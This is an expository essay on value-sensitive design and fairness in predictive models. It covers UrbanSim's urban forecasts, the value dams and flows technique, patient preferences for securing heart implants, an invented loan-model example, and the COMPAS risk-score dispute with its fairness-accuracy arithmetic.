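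The partners could also ask for new indicators. The team considered these requests alongside gaps in its own list of things people value about cities, and practical matters such as cost, available data and legal requirements. It rejected a simple majority vote because some issues, such as wheelchair access, matter morally even if they affect few people. The process produced 13 new indicators.

| Category | Indicators before | Added |
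|---|---|---|
| Land use and real estate | 23 | 0 |
| Households and population | 10 | 1 |
| Employment | 8 | 0 |
| Transportation | 0 | 8 |
| Environmental impacts | 0 | 4 |

Before the partners asked, a group worried about sprawl could look up real estate figures in UrbanSim but not greenhouse gas emissions. The designers cared about the environment, but reporting emissions required a closer connection to the separate travel model, which was technically difficult to build. In Friedman and Nissenbaum's terms, the omission looks like technical bias, and an analysis of the designers' opinions alone would probably have missed it. Asking outside groups what they needed helped make emissions figures a priority.

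To find out whether advocacy pages made the system seem less fair, the researchers interviewed 20 Seattle residents for 90 minutes each. They asked whether each part of the system would be acceptable as the only information UrbanSim provided about indicators. Only 20% said yes for the technical documentation and 15% to 30% for any one organization's page, but 55% said yes for everything together. Also, 55% said the whole system wouldn't unfairly discriminate against anyone, compared with 35% for the documentation and 10% to 25% for a single organization's page.

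This is decent evidence that showing several viewpoints beside the documentation works better than showing one viewpoint alone. But 55% of 20 people is only 11, and half of the participants had postgraduate degrees. They were also judging how fair the system seemed, not using it in a real dispute. Participants didn't see the neutral pages as entirely neutral either, as 71% thought the documentation was useful for advocating particular views. One participant expected a property developer and a neighborhood opposing a new building to "fact pick" from the same information.

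The team also opened the program itself to inspection by publishing its source code, bug reports and plans. Each new version was tested automatically, and a real traffic light in the laboratory turned red when a test failed. Outsiders could therefore check that the program worked as intended, but it could pass every test and still forecast badly.

### Testing the forecasts against the past

The team tested UrbanSim's forecasts for the Eugene-Springfield area in Oregon by starting the model with 1980 data, simulating the years up to 1994, and comparing its predictions with what happened. Friedman and colleagues report a correlation of 0.917 (the maximum is 1) between the predicted and actual density of jobs. This is less impressive than it sounds because most of a city's jobs are probably still in the same districts 14 years later, so a forecast of no change might also have scored well.

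A good average score also doesn't show how wrong a particular forecast might be. One way to estimate this is to run the model many times with slightly different inputs and random numbers, and report the range that covers 90% of the results. Ševčíková and colleagues did this for the number of households in each of 265 zones of Eugene-Springfield in the year 2000. If the ranges were right, about 90% of them would have contained the true number, but only 38% did. Every run used the same simplified model of the city, so the ranges didn't account for errors that all the runs shared.

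The researchers got much better results with Bayesian melding, a statistical method that also uses real data from a year partway through the simulation. They ran the model 200 times from 1980, compared each run with the actual number of households in Eugene-Springfield in 1994, and gave more weight to inputs that produced better matches. They then measured the error in the 1994 predictions, scaled it up for the six further years, and widened the ranges accordingly. The new 90% ranges contained the true number 88% of the time.

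The test gave the model an advantage that a real planner wouldn't have. It centered the outside forecasts of regional growth on the totals the region actually reached in 2000, whereas a forecast made in 1978 had overestimated the population by more than 17%. The researchers allowed for large errors in those totals and expected the choice of center to make little difference.

Even accurate ranges can be too wide to help much, particularly for small areas. For the three zones within eight minutes of the city center, the range was 288 to 1,155 households, and the true figure was 649. For the 76 zones within 11 minutes, the range was 19,674 to 28,950, and the true figure was 24,249. A resident asking about one neighborhood would therefore get a much less precise forecast than an official asking about the whole inner city.

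Planners around Seattle used this method in an official forecast in 2013. Ševčíková, Simonson and Jensen (2015), in *Assessing and integrating uncertainty into land-use forecasting*, believe that no metropolitan planning organization had done so before. The Puget Sound Regional Council published a range beside each forecast, with a 10% chance that the true number would fall below it and a 10% chance that it would fall above. The model predicted jobs less accurately than households in its validation test. For the area around North Bend and Snoqualmie, the 2040 range was wider for jobs (9,918 to 15,358) than for households (6,717 to 8,803).

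The ranges also affected which corrections the council accepted. Local government staff on its technical advisory committee reviewed the forecasts and suggested other figures. The council was more likely to accept a suggestion inside the range, while one outside it prompted a search for errors in the model and needed more evidence. This is sensible, but the range is wide where the model predicts badly, so an official can move the forecast a long way there without having to justify it.

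### When a group wants an indicator the model predicts badly

An earthquake in 2001 damaged Seattle's Alaskan Way Viaduct, an elevated waterfront highway, and everyone agreed that it had to come down. Environmentalists and transit advocates questioned whether the city needed to replace all of its capacity. Their opponents feared terrible traffic, so commute time mattered most to them, but this indicator was very uncertain. The state transportation department gave no range when it forecast that a morning trip across the city would take about ten minutes longer with improved streets and transit than with a new elevated highway.

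Ševčíková, Raftery and Waddell (2011), in *Uncertain benefits*, combined UrbanSim with the regional travel model to forecast commutes in 2020. They compared replacing the viaduct at equal capacity with a deliberately harsh alternative, removing it and doing nothing to compensate. Removal added about six minutes on average on the eight routes that used the viaduct, but the 95% range for the difference included zero on each route.

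This shows that the model couldn't rule out a difference of zero, even in a worst case, but the middle estimate was a longer trip on all eight routes, so removing the viaduct might still have done harm. Either side could therefore cite part of the result. Ševčíková and Nichols (2021), in *Land use uncertainty in transportation forecast*, found a similar problem when they simulated allowing more building around light rail stations. They report that, in many cases, comparing single-number forecasts would have led to very different conclusions from comparing ranges.

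If the model predicts an indicator badly, the UrbanSim project's own values support publishing it with a range, because accountability requires people to have an appropriate level of confidence in the output. Leaving the indicator out would penalize a group for having concerns that are hard to simulate. Publishing it as a single number would suit the group better but would mislead everyone about how much to trust it.

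Bayesian melding needs real figures from a later year to measure the model's errors, so the Puget Sound council could produce ranges only for households, population and jobs. Without such figures for greenhouse gas emissions, a forecast of them would have had no range, and readers might easily have thought it more certain than the jobs forecast. Collecting better data would help, so deciding what to measure is partly a question of fairness. The team's rules for adding indicators considered whether data were available but included no test of how accurate the forecast would be.

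Better data might also confirm that the model is bad at predicting what a group cares about. The realtors could then go to a public meeting with a fairly precise forecast of households, while the environmental group's range for emissions might be too wide to show which plan was better. Value-sensitive design gives planners a reason to be honest about that difference in precision, but no rule for how wide a range must be before they should drop the indicator.

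## A company's code library and implanted heart devices

The UrbanSim team could leave conflicts between stakeholders to elected officials, but product designers usually have to settle such conflicts themselves because they must decide which features to include. Researchers faced this problem with a code library at a large software company and with security systems for implanted heart devices. Both projects explicitly applied value-sensitive design and narrowed their options with a technique called value dams and flows, the closest thing the method has to a rule for choosing.

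### Trade-offs, conflicts and tensions

In *Value Sensitive Design*, their book on the method, Friedman and Hendry (2019) distinguish three terms designers can use for a clash of values. If designers call it a trade-off, they assume that more of one value means less of another. If they call it a value conflict, they accept that the values may oppose each other but leave open whether one has to lose. If they call it a value tension, they look for a balance that keeps each value intact. People working with the method first spoke of trade-offs, then of value conflicts, and now prefer value tensions.

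The book uses privacy and security as its example. If the two are treated as a trade-off, people are either left alone or watched for their own protection. A team that thinks in terms of conflict might notice that an isolated office network, with no wireless or internet connection, provides both but makes information harder to reach. A team that thinks in terms of tension might let people stay anonymous for some kinds of information and require a known source for others.

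Friedman and Hendry prefer the third framing because designers who expect a trade-off tend to look only for trade-offs. They are reporting their own experience, not a tested result, but it fits the work of Rodolfa and colleagues, who narrowed a gap between groups with less loss of accuracy once they stopped insisting on the model's top 150 names. Friedman and Hendry accept that some cases really are trade-offs.

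They also let designers study a single value for a while, as long as the designers later consider what they learn alongside the other values. A lender's developers could spend a month on false positive rates alone, but before changing the threshold they would have to ask how many more people would end up with debts they couldn't repay.

Tensions persist when people ignore them. Friedman and Hendry describe a newspaper that installed a computer system in which editors could open reporters' drafts without asking or telling them. Editors wanted to know how stories were going, but reporters wanted to keep their drafts private until they were ready. When the reporters found out, some hid their drafts in files with obscure names.

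The book gives two pieces of general advice to designers who are stuck. One is to seek agreement on features rather than on the reasons for them. A person who wants to save money and a person who wants to save energy can both support a system that runs the dishwasher at off-peak hours. The other is to pause, since a better idea may turn up or circumstances may change. Pausing is reasonable for a product that nobody has yet, but less attractive when a system is already harming people.

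Friedman and Hendry acknowledge that their ways of identifying stakeholders provide no principled framework for weighing one group's interests against another's. They also leave open when an indirect stakeholder's interests should override a direct stakeholder's. Two years later, Friedman, Harbers and colleagues (2021) still listed value tensions, and the framing and prioritizing of values, among eight grand challenges for the method. The lack of a framework matters a great deal for predictive models, such as those used in lending, because the lender is a direct stakeholder and the applicant usually isn't.

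### How dams and flows work

A University of Washington *Glossary* lists several ways to deal with a value tension. Designers can do some kind of cost-benefit analysis, use dams and flows, find a design that resolves the tension, or talk it through and accept that it will stay unresolved.

The designers start with a list of possible features or policies and ask stakeholders about each one. They remove the value dams, which are options that even a small share of stakeholders strongly oppose. From the rest, they favor the value flows, which are options that many stakeholders want. Friedman and colleagues report that researchers have put the cut-off for a dam at around 7–10%, and they call the right figure an open research question.

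Because of the order of the steps, a feature that 60% of people want is dropped if 10% strongly oppose it. A few strong objections therefore outweigh many mild preferences, whereas a majority vote would keep the feature.

Friedman and Hendry found it more useful to ask people about a specific feature than to ask them to balance two values in the abstract. For example, asking people to set a slider between reputation and trust was less useful than asking how strongly they agreed, from 1 to 5, that they would be less inclined to trust an anonymous reply. Other designers put numerical weights on values, as some have for smart meters, but the dams and flows method needs only opinions about concrete options.

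Jessica Miller, Friedman and their colleagues developed the technique in 2007 while designing the code library, which engineers at the company would use to share code, ask questions and post answers. Friedman and Hendry explain that such systems are notorious for failing, partly because a few people do all the contributing while many others benefit.

The main tension was between privacy and awareness of how colleagues use the library. A contributor may like to see that 40 people have reused her code, but an engineer who looks up something basic may not want his manager to know. The team surveyed stakeholders about technical features, such as anonymous posts and public usage figures, and about management policies, such as whether contributions should count in performance reviews.

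Recording each person's searches and requests turned out to be a dam. Reporting how often people used each contribution was a flow, as was reporting how users ranked the posts. The team therefore built a library that counted uses and ranked content but kept no record of who was searching.

This solution worked because privacy depended on data about the person searching, while awareness depended on data about the code. A lender can rarely separate fairness from accuracy this way, because its accuracy and the gap between groups both come from the same decisions about the same applicants.

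The team also had to judge whose interests should come first, which the survey didn't settle. They chose to design the library around the contributors, because contributors had to put in a lot of effort and got little back. The team had a practical reason too, since a library without contributors would be empty. A lender has no such reason to put refused applicants first, because it can do business without them.

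The team built the library for one unit, which adopted it, and management then released it to more than 30,000 software engineers. Such systems often fail, so this is decent evidence of a good design. It is weaker evidence that the balance between privacy and awareness was right, because people will use a helpful tool at work even if they dislike some things about it. Friedman and colleagues warn that low-level employees may have little control over a system, and say that designers must give them a way to raise concerns with as little risk as possible.

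### What heart patients wanted

A pacemaker corrects the heart's rhythm, and an implanted defibrillator can shock the heart out of a potentially fatal rhythm. Doctors can adjust newer models by radio from several meters away. In 2008, researchers showed that someone with cheap home-made equipment could change the settings on one defibrillator, read private information about the patient, or make the device deliver a large shock. The researchers thought the risk to patients was low at the time but might become much greater as the radio range increased.

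A password on an implanted defibrillator would keep attackers out, but it might also keep out the staff of an unfamiliar hospital, who have to switch the device off before an emergency operation so that it doesn't shock the patient. Security and safety therefore conflict in this design, even though both protect the patient.

Denning, Borning and colleagues (2010), in *Patients, Pacemakers, and Implantable Defibrillators*, asked patients at a Boston clinic about eight possible designs. They interviewed 17 people but excluded four interviews because of missing answers or irregular questions. The remaining 13 patients had an average age of about 68. Nine had pacemakers and four had defibrillators. The interviewer showed them a rough mock-up of each design and asked what was good and bad about it. Patients then said which designs they liked, disliked and would choose. Eleven gave usable ratings.

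| Design | How emergency staff get access | Liked | Disliked | Would choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical alert bracelet | Read a password engraved on the back | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Visible tattoo | Scan a barcode on the skin | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Ultraviolet tattoo | Scan a barcode that shows only under black light | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Plain wristband | Take it off, which unlocks the implant | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Emergency wristband, which warns of magnets and dials 911 | Take it off | 5 | 3 | 3 |
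| Wristband with an extra function the patient picks | Take it off | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Self-unlocking implant | None needed, since the implant detects the emergency | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Contact device | Hold a hospital device against the patient's body | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The patients' reasons went beyond security. Several other security specialists had suggested tattooing the password on the patient, and the researchers included the idea to test their suspicion that patients would hate it. One patient, who was Jewish, said that a tattoo on the arm meant a concentration camp to her. Another associated tattoos with drunks. Some people didn't want a bracelet or wristband that would reveal their illness to strangers, and one said the bracelet would make her feel like an invalid.

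Strict use of dams would have left one of the eight designs, the contact device, which only three of the 11 patients liked. Every other design had at least two objectors (18% of the group), so any cut-off between 7% and 10% would have removed it. But patients had said that they disliked a design, not that they strongly opposed it, so this test is harsher than the technique requires.

Denning and colleagues then looked for a small set of designs that would give each patient at least one acceptable choice, rather than a single design that nobody disliked. They started with the contact device, because no patient disliked it, and added the emergency wristband, because more patients liked it than any other design. With these two, seven of the 11 patients had a design they liked.

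The self-unlocking implant had better overall ratings than the ultraviolet tattoo, but most of the people who liked it also liked the contact device, so adding it would have helped few patients who didn't already have a good option. The two people who liked the ultraviolet tattoo liked neither of the first two designs, so the researchers made the tattoo their third choice. These three designs gave nine patients something they liked, and the other two patients didn't like any of the eight designs.

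Letting patients choose a system is a clever way to avoid a trade-off, but the researchers describe several drawbacks. Emergency staff would lose time working out which system a patient had. Hospitals would have to buy several kinds of equipment and train people to use them, and manufacturers would have to pay for clinical trials to get each system approved. Some patients would find the choice stressful. So the freedom to choose could make patients less safe, which is the problem the designs were supposed to solve.

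The study interviewed only eleven patients from one clinic, so it can't show how popular these designs would be, and the researchers drew no definitive statistical conclusions. An emergency room nurse might strongly oppose having three systems, and her objection would be a dam if the study had included her. Friedman and Hendry mention a later study by some of the same researchers that did include medical providers.

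### A choice among four loan models

Neither project involved choosing a predictive model, but the same procedure can be applied to an invented case. Suppose a lender has four models for screening loan applicants. It asks 500 potential applicants which models they would want and which they strongly oppose. Of the people asked, 475 belong to group A and 25 to group B, in line with each group's share of the lender's customers.

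| Model | Accuracy | False positive rate, A | False positive rate, B | Strongly opposed in A | Strongly opposed in B | Opposed, all 500 | Want it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 10% | 30% | 0 | 25 | 5% | 60% |
| 2 | 81% | 11% | 22% | 0 | 15 | 3% | 50% |
| 3 | 79% | 13% | 17% | 19 | 1 | 4% | 40% |
| 4 | 74% | 20% | 20% | 95 | 0 | 19% | 10% |

These four models form a Pareto frontier, meaning that no available alternative to any of them is better on one measure without being worse on another. Each model down the table is less accurate than the one above it but has a smaller gap between the groups. The lender has already found any improvements on one measure that didn't worsen the other, so it does face a trade-off, even if the designers prefer another term.

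With a cut-off of 7%, the lender removes only Model 4, the one that treats the groups equally. Of the remaining three, it favors Model 1 because the most people want it. All 25 people in group B strongly oppose Model 1, which wrongly refuses three in ten of those who would repay, but they are too few to change the choice.

The arithmetic is simple. If only one group objects to a model, the opposition in the whole survey is

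share opposed = group's share of those asked × share of the group that objects

If a group makes up 5% of those asked, its members alone cannot reach the 7% cut-off, even if they all object. A group that makes up 20% reaches it once 35% of its members object. The technique therefore protects a minority opinion only if enough people hold it, and the people a model harms most may be a very small part of the public.

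The lender could instead count each group separately. It would then reject Model 1 because everyone in group B opposes it, Model 2 because 60% of group B oppose it, and Model 4 because 20% of group A oppose it. Model 3 would remain, with 4% opposed in each group. The same answers now lead to a different model, which is three points less accurate than the first and has a gap of four percentage points instead of 20.

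Separate counting seems much closer to the spirit of the method, which gives priority to strongly affected people. But it lets a few people in a small group veto a model. Any two people can do so in a group of 25, where they make up 8%, and any one person can in a group of 14 or fewer. If the lender also splits its customers by age, sex and disability, it will soon have many groups that small, and probably no model will pass in all of them.

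The lender can't use Denning and colleagues' solution either. Patients can wear different devices, but if applicants could choose which model scored them, anyone who understood the models would pick the one most likely to approve them, whether or not they could repay.

Before it counts anything, the lender also has to make sure that people understand what they are judging. Few applicants know what a false positive rate is, and a person in group B may not know that the model makes more mistakes about her group. Friedman and Hendry advise asking about concrete features, so the lender could ask whether she would accept a model that wrongly refuses three in ten of the people in her group who would have repaid. It should also ask whether she wants a model at all. If a survey lists only four models, respondents can't say that none of them is acceptable. A stakeholder body in Amsterdam took that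 position on a system for screening welfare applications.

### Preferences and what is right

Even a perfect survey would show only what people want, and that doesn't by itself show what anyone ought to do. A designer who concludes that the most popular option is therefore the right one commits what philosophers call the naturalistic fallacy.

The loan example shows that this is a practical worry. Model 1 wins the first count because most people gain a little from it, but that doesn't justify the harm to group B. Vetoes can also work against the weaker group. If another 20 people in group A strongly opposed Model 3 because they didn't want the lender to do business with group B, their prejudice would count as much as a refused applicant's grievance. Opposition would rise from 4% to 8%, and the lender would remove the one model that both groups could otherwise accept.

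Friedman and Hendry's advice to agree on features and set reasons aside would make this harder to notice. They do say designers still need to understand people's reasons, and they recommend asking "why?" repeatedly in interviews, which might well expose the 20 people. But their procedure never has the designer discount an objection because the reason for it is bad.

The heart study has a milder version of the problem. Ten of the 12 patients who gave a clear answer weren't worried that someone might change their device's settings without permission. One said it was ridiculous to worry about the device's security. Yet seven of nine agreed that something should be done to protect future devices. Patients are the best judges of whether a wristband would embarrass them, but they aren't experts on radio attacks, and they may like a design that isn't secure.

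Some critics think the problem is with the whole method, not just one technique. Noëmi Manders-Huits argued in 2011 that value-sensitive design needs an ethical theory, because without one designers can't tell which of the values they collect deserve support or how to resolve conflicts between them. Alina Huldtgren, who trained at Friedman's own laboratory, and Naomi Jacobs have also argued that the method needs ethical commitments.

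Other researchers have tried to supply the theory. Aimee van Wynsberghe, for example, adapted the method for healthcare robots by building it on the ethics of care, whose four elements are attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness. This gives the designer of a hospital robot much clearer guidance on what to look for. But the four elements can conflict, just as privacy and security can, and the theory doesn't rank them. A theory with only one basic value, such as utilitarianism, avoids that difficulty by judging everything by its effect on well-being, but many stakeholders would reject the theory.

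Friedman and Hendry reply that resolving a tension may require both evidence about what stakeholders consider important and reasoning about benefits and harms, and that this reasoning may explicitly draw on a moral framework. The final decision is the designer's responsibility. On this view, the method allows designers to use an ethical theory without requiring a particular one, which is useful because people apply the method to projects as different as web browsers and war crimes archives.

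The reply is fair, but it leaves the hardest question to the designer, who may work for the lender. It also makes the method sound more neutral than it is. The method's definition of value focuses on ethics and morality, and designers using it are supposed to pay particular attention to strongly affected people when a moral issue is involved. These are ethical commitments, though they are too general to settle the choice between Model 2 and Model 3.

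There is also a narrower defense of dams and flows, in which designers could first use other reasoning to rule out unacceptable options, then count preferences only among the rest. If several options remain and none is clearly better overall, letting patients decide is a good way to choose and doesn't confuse popularity with rightness. Denning and colleagues did something like this when they set out requirements that any security system should satisfy to some degree, including access in an emergency. But they didn't apply the requirements as a strict filter. They showed patients the bracelet to learn what patients thought of it, even though they knew that an accident could destroy it and lock doctors out.

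For the lender, this would mean setting a maximum gap between the groups before surveying anyone. If the limit were ten percentage points, the lender would rule out Models 1 and 2, then use the survey to choose between Models 3 and 4. That protects group B however few of its members answer the survey. But most of the decision now depends on the ten-point limit, which the survey can't supply.

Friedman and Hendry's last answer to demands of this kind is the motto "progress, not perfection." Philosophers have argued about values for thousands of years without settling on an ideal account, and engineers have to build things in the meantime. That is a good reason not to wait for a complete theory, but it doesn't excuse leaving the figure of ten unexplained. If a lender published its reasons for the limit, refused applicants would at least have something definite to dispute.

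## COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants

The lender in the loan example limited the gap between two groups' false positive rates, but people can disagree about which gap to limit. In 2016 they disagreed publicly over COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. ProPublica, an American news organization, reported that the score was biased against Black defendants. The score's developer, Northpointe, replied that a given score meant the same thing for Black and white defendants. Both sides had good evidence, and according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the investigation helped propel research into algorithmic fairness. Value-sensitive design played no part in the dispute, so it can only be applied to COMPAS in hindsight.

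Northpointe, now called Equivant, bases its scores on 137 questions. Defendants answer some, and the rest of the answers come from criminal records. Race is not an input, but education and employment are, according to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*. The company kept the exact calculations secret. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Broward County, Florida, used them mainly to decide whether to release a defendant before trial. The judge who reads the score is therefore a direct stakeholder, and the defendant is an indirect one.

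### ProPublica's analysis and Northpointe's reply

ProPublica used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County scored in 2013 and 2014. According to *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the journalists kept the 11,757 people scored before trial and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, leaving out traffic tickets and some minor violations. They checked 400 random cases and found matching errors in 3.75%.

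For the main comparison, the journalists used 7,214 defendants with two years of records and treated any medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending. The figures below are calculated from their counts.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Share flagged | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
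| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| False discovery rate | 37.0% | 40.9% |
| Accuracy | 63.8% | 67.0% |

ProPublica based its accusation of bias on the false positive and false negative rates. A Black defendant who was not arrested again was nearly twice as likely as a white one to have a medium or high score. Among defendants who were arrested again, white defendants were far more likely to have a low score.

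ProPublica also reported that the score was right 61% of the time, but that figure is the share of flagged people who were arrested again. Across all 7,214 defendants, the score was right 65.4% of the time. A rule that flagged nobody would have been right 54.9% of the time, so the score contained some information, but not much.

Differences in criminal history explain part of the racial gap. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) looked only at defendants with no new arrest and found that the odds of a medium or high score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, prior offenses and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.72 times as high. She also found a large gap at a higher threshold than ProPublica's, which some critics thought was too low.

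Northpointe's reply relied on the false discovery rate. Among defendants whom COMPAS flagged, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants had a new arrest, so a flag was about equally reliable for both. Individual scores were also calibrated. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) report in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* that 61% of Black defendants and 60% of white defendants who scored seven had a new arrest. Calibration matters in a courtroom because if a seven meant a 70% risk for one race and a 50% risk for the other, judges would have to consider a defendant's race to read the score correctly.

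But the score did not mean the same thing for women and men. ProPublica found that 47.5% of women with a high score reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. By Northpointe's standard, then, Broward County was treating women unfairly. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but the county didn't use it.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues also show that a calibrated score can be used to discriminate deliberately. Suppose 20% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants would reoffend, and a judge detains anyone whose risk is above 30%. A malicious developer uses prior arrests to sort Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores white defendants' prior arrests and gives them all 20%. People of both races with a score of 20% reoffend 20% of the time, so the score passes Northpointe's kind of test. Yet the judge detains some Black defendants but no white defendants,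 even the most dangerous. The example is hypothetical, but outsiders can't easily rule out such a design when a company keeps its calculations secret.

### Why the measures can't all be equal

Northpointe could not have satisfied ProPublica just by improving the same kind of score. Chouldechova, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, showed this with an identity linking the false positive rate, the false discovery rate, the true positive rate and the base rate. The true positive rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags, or one minus the false negative rate.

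Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*. The number who reoffend is *pN*, and the model flags a share of them equal to the true positive rate (TPR):

true positives = TPR × *pN*

If the false discovery rate (FDR) is 37%, there are 37 false positives for every 63 true positives. In general, the ratio is FDR to 1 − FDR:

false positives = TPR × *pN* × FDR / (1 − FDR)

The false positive rate (FPR) divides this by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who don't reoffend. *N* cancels, which leaves

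FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × FDR / (1 − FDR) × TPR

For Black defendants in Broward County, this gives 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 44.8%. For white defendants, it gives 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 = 23.5%.

The identity follows from the definitions alone, so it holds for any model. The first term depends only on the base rate, which the developer doesn't control. If two groups have different base rates, their false discovery, false positive and true positive rates can't all match unless the model makes no false positives. Chouldechova notes that Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for average scores at about the same time. The same arithmetic applies to Smart Check, Amsterdam's model for screening welfare applications.

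A developer can make two of the three rates equal, but the third will then differ. The table shows what would happen if a score gave Black defendants the same two rates that white defendants had in Broward County.

| Rates made equal | Rate that still differs | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| False discovery and false positive | False negative rate | 68% | 48% |
| False discovery and false negative | False positive rate | 38% | 23% |
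| False positive and false negative | False discovery rate | 30% | 41% |

The first choice would miss about two-thirds of the Black defendants who went on to have a new arrest, up from 28% under COMPAS. The second would keep much of the gap that ProPublica criticized. Chouldechova thinks the third may be preferable, at least in some cases, and a court could come close to it by using different thresholds for each race. But 70% of flagged Black defendants would then have a new arrest, compared with 59% of flagged white defendants, which Northpointe could reasonably call unfair to white defendants.

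Chouldechova also calculated how unequal error rates would affect sentences if flagged defendants got the longest sentence allowed and everyone else got the shortest. Among people who don't reoffend, the difference in average sentence between the races would equal the difference in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the longest and shortest sentences. With sentences of 0 to 12 months and the Broward figures, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve an average of 2.6 months more than their white counterparts. No court used this rule, but it shows why someone might care more about error rates than about whether a flag is equally reliable for both races.

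The two sides mostly considered the score from different people's points of view. Northpointe's measure is useful to a judge who wants to know how much to trust a score. ProPublica's is closer to the concerns of a defendant who would not reoffend and wants to avoid jail. Value-sensitive design counts both as stakeholders and gives extra attention to anyone the system strongly affects, which favors the defendant. But people whom a released defendant might harm are also indirect stakeholders, and they have reason to care about false negatives. Identifying all these stakeholders doesn't determine which rate should be equal.

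### Fairness against accuracy

Courts also have to consider how many correct decisions they would lose by making a measure more equal across groups. Suppose a court handles 100 people from each of two groups, and an accurate score puts everyone's risk of reoffending at either 70% or 30%. Group 1 has 50 people at 70% and 50 at 30%. Group 2 has 30 at 70% and 70 at 30%.

If the court flags everyone with a 70% risk score, it has a 70% chance of being right about each person, so its accuracy is 70%. No other rule based on these scores can be more accurate. But the court flags 50% of group 1 and 30% of group 2, a gap of 20 percentage points.

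The court can narrow the gap by flagging fewer high-risk people in group 1 or more low-risk people in group 2. Each switched decision narrows the gap by one point and lowers the chance of being right about that person from 70% to 30%, which means 0.4 fewer correct decisions on average. Out of 200 decisions, ten switches lead to an average of four fewer correct ones, and 20 switches lead to eight fewer. The table shows the results if the court keeps the total number of flags at 80.

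| Flagged in group 1 | Flagged in group 2 | Gap in share flagged | Accuracy | Expected reoffenders among people not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 20 points | 70% | 36 |
| 45 | 35 | 10 points | 68% | 38 |
| 40 | 40 | 0 | 66% | 40 |

These three options lie on the Pareto frontier because, with these scores, the court can't narrow the gap further without losing accuracy. Choosing a point on the frontier is a separate problem. Some designers of smart meters approached it by giving values numerical weights.

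Two policies at the same point on the frontier can affect people very differently. The court could also close the gap by flagging 30 people in each group. Compared with the first row, this would release 20 more high-risk people from group 1, about 14 of whom would reoffend. Or it could flag 50 in each group, which would detain 20 more low-risk people from group 2, about 14 of whom would not have reoffended. Both options have 66% accuracy and no gap, but the first leads to more crime and the second to more needless detention. A chart of accuracy against the gap would not show this difference, so a value-sensitive designer would need to ask about it separately.

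Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated how fairness requirements would affect public safety in Broward County. They used ProPublica's data on 3,377 Black and white defendants to build their own model of violent reoffending, without race as an input, and compared rules that each detained 30% of defendants. The safest rule applied a single risk threshold to everyone, and it detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white ones. Each rule with an added fairness requirement released a somewhat more dangerous group of defendants.

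| Requirement | Share of detainees whom the safest rule would release | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share detained in each race | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal share detained among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

These figures date from 2017 and come from one county, and the 9% rise is relative to the crime that would happen anyway. The researchers gave all violent crimes equal weight and all detentions equal weight. They also left out long-term effects, such as how time in jail changes someone's chances of reoffending. The estimates show that the loss can be substantial, but another court couldn't assume that its own would be similar.

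Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, described the shape of the frontier more generally. They considered every possible decision rule for a yes-or-no choice, including rules that treat groups differently, and proved that for a wide range of fairness measures, the best rules apply a separate risk threshold to each group. The reasoning is simplest when the measure is the share of each group detained. If a court detains a lower-risk person and releases a higher-risk person from the same group, it can prevent more crime by swapping them, and the group's share stays the same.

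For some fairness measures, however, the best rule may select people whose risk is *below* a threshold. Suppose flags are right 70% of the time for one group and 59% for another, and the court wants those figures to match. It could flag low-risk people in the first group in place of some of the riskiest ones. This would bring the two figures closer together, but the court would jail safer people and release more dangerous ones. A measure that improves as a result is probably a poor measure of fairness.

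Wilms and Heitz also found that the frontier's position depends on how risk is spread within each group, what each outcome is worth to the people involved, and the fairness measure, but not on the technique a developer uses. No algorithm can get past the frontier with the same information about each person, but better information can move it. If an extra question split group 1's 50 high-risk people into 25 at 95% and 25 at 45%, the court could stop flagging the 25 at 45%. Its accuracy would rise from 70% to about 71%, and the gap would shrink from 20 points to five.

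Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026), in *First-See-Then-Design*, measured the benefits and harms of decisions directly instead of counting correct predictions. In a German lending dataset, they found that a lender could keep about 98% of its maximum benefit while doing as well as possible for the worst-off group, but less than 75% if the groups' benefits had to be exactly equal. They recommend showing stakeholders the available options before anyone settles on a fairness requirement, which fits with value-sensitive design.

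In the same example, rules that used some randomness did better than fixed thresholds. This result is probably compatible with Wilms and Heitz's, despite seeming to contradict it. Gupta and colleagues' fixed rules could only select people above a threshold, while Wilms and Heitz also allowed rules that select people below one.

A court or regulator could use such a frontier to check whether a developer had given up more accuracy than necessary. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) estimates the best achievable frontier using only each person's group and probability of the outcome. But if the probabilities come from biased arrest records, the estimated frontier will have the same bias.

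### Is the conflict overstated?

A fairness requirement limits which models a developer can choose. The best remaining model can't be more accurate than the best model overall, but it may be just as accurate. Often, many models perform about equally well on a task while treating groups quite differently. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining deliberation*, therefore warns against assuming in advance that fairness will reduce accuracy.

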